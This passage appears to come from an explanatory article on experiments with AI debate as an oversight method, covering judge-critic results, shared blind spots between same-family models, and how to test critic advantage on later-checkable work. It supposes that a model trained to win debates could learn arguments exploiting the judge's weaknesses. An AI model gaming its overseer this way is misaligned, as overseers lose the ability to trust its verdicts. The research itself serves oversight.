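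Even among checkable tasks, the results don't transfer reliably. Simpler instructions improved the Qwen judge's verdicts after consultancy but worsened those of the gpt-oss judge. All the judges came from the same model families as their critics, so judge and critic may miss the same errors. The experiments also measured single verdicts and didn't train models on the results. A model trained to win these debates could learn arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses, and a fixed set of transcripts can't reveal this.

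Elasky and colleagues recommend that before relying on debate, developers measure whether the critic is better than the judge on a small sample of the intended work with known answers. The hardest problem is that there are no known answers for work nobody can check. Developers would have to assume that a critic better than the judge on programs is also better on research plans.

The researchers could test part of that assumption on work that becomes checkable later. For example, judges could predict whether a drug will have the claimed effect before anyone runs the proposed experiment, and the researchers could score the predictions against the result. This would take longer than running a program, produce fewer cases, and miss proposals that get the right result for the wrong reason. But it would show whether a critic's advantage on programming problems holds when the judge can't trace the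 answer step by step.
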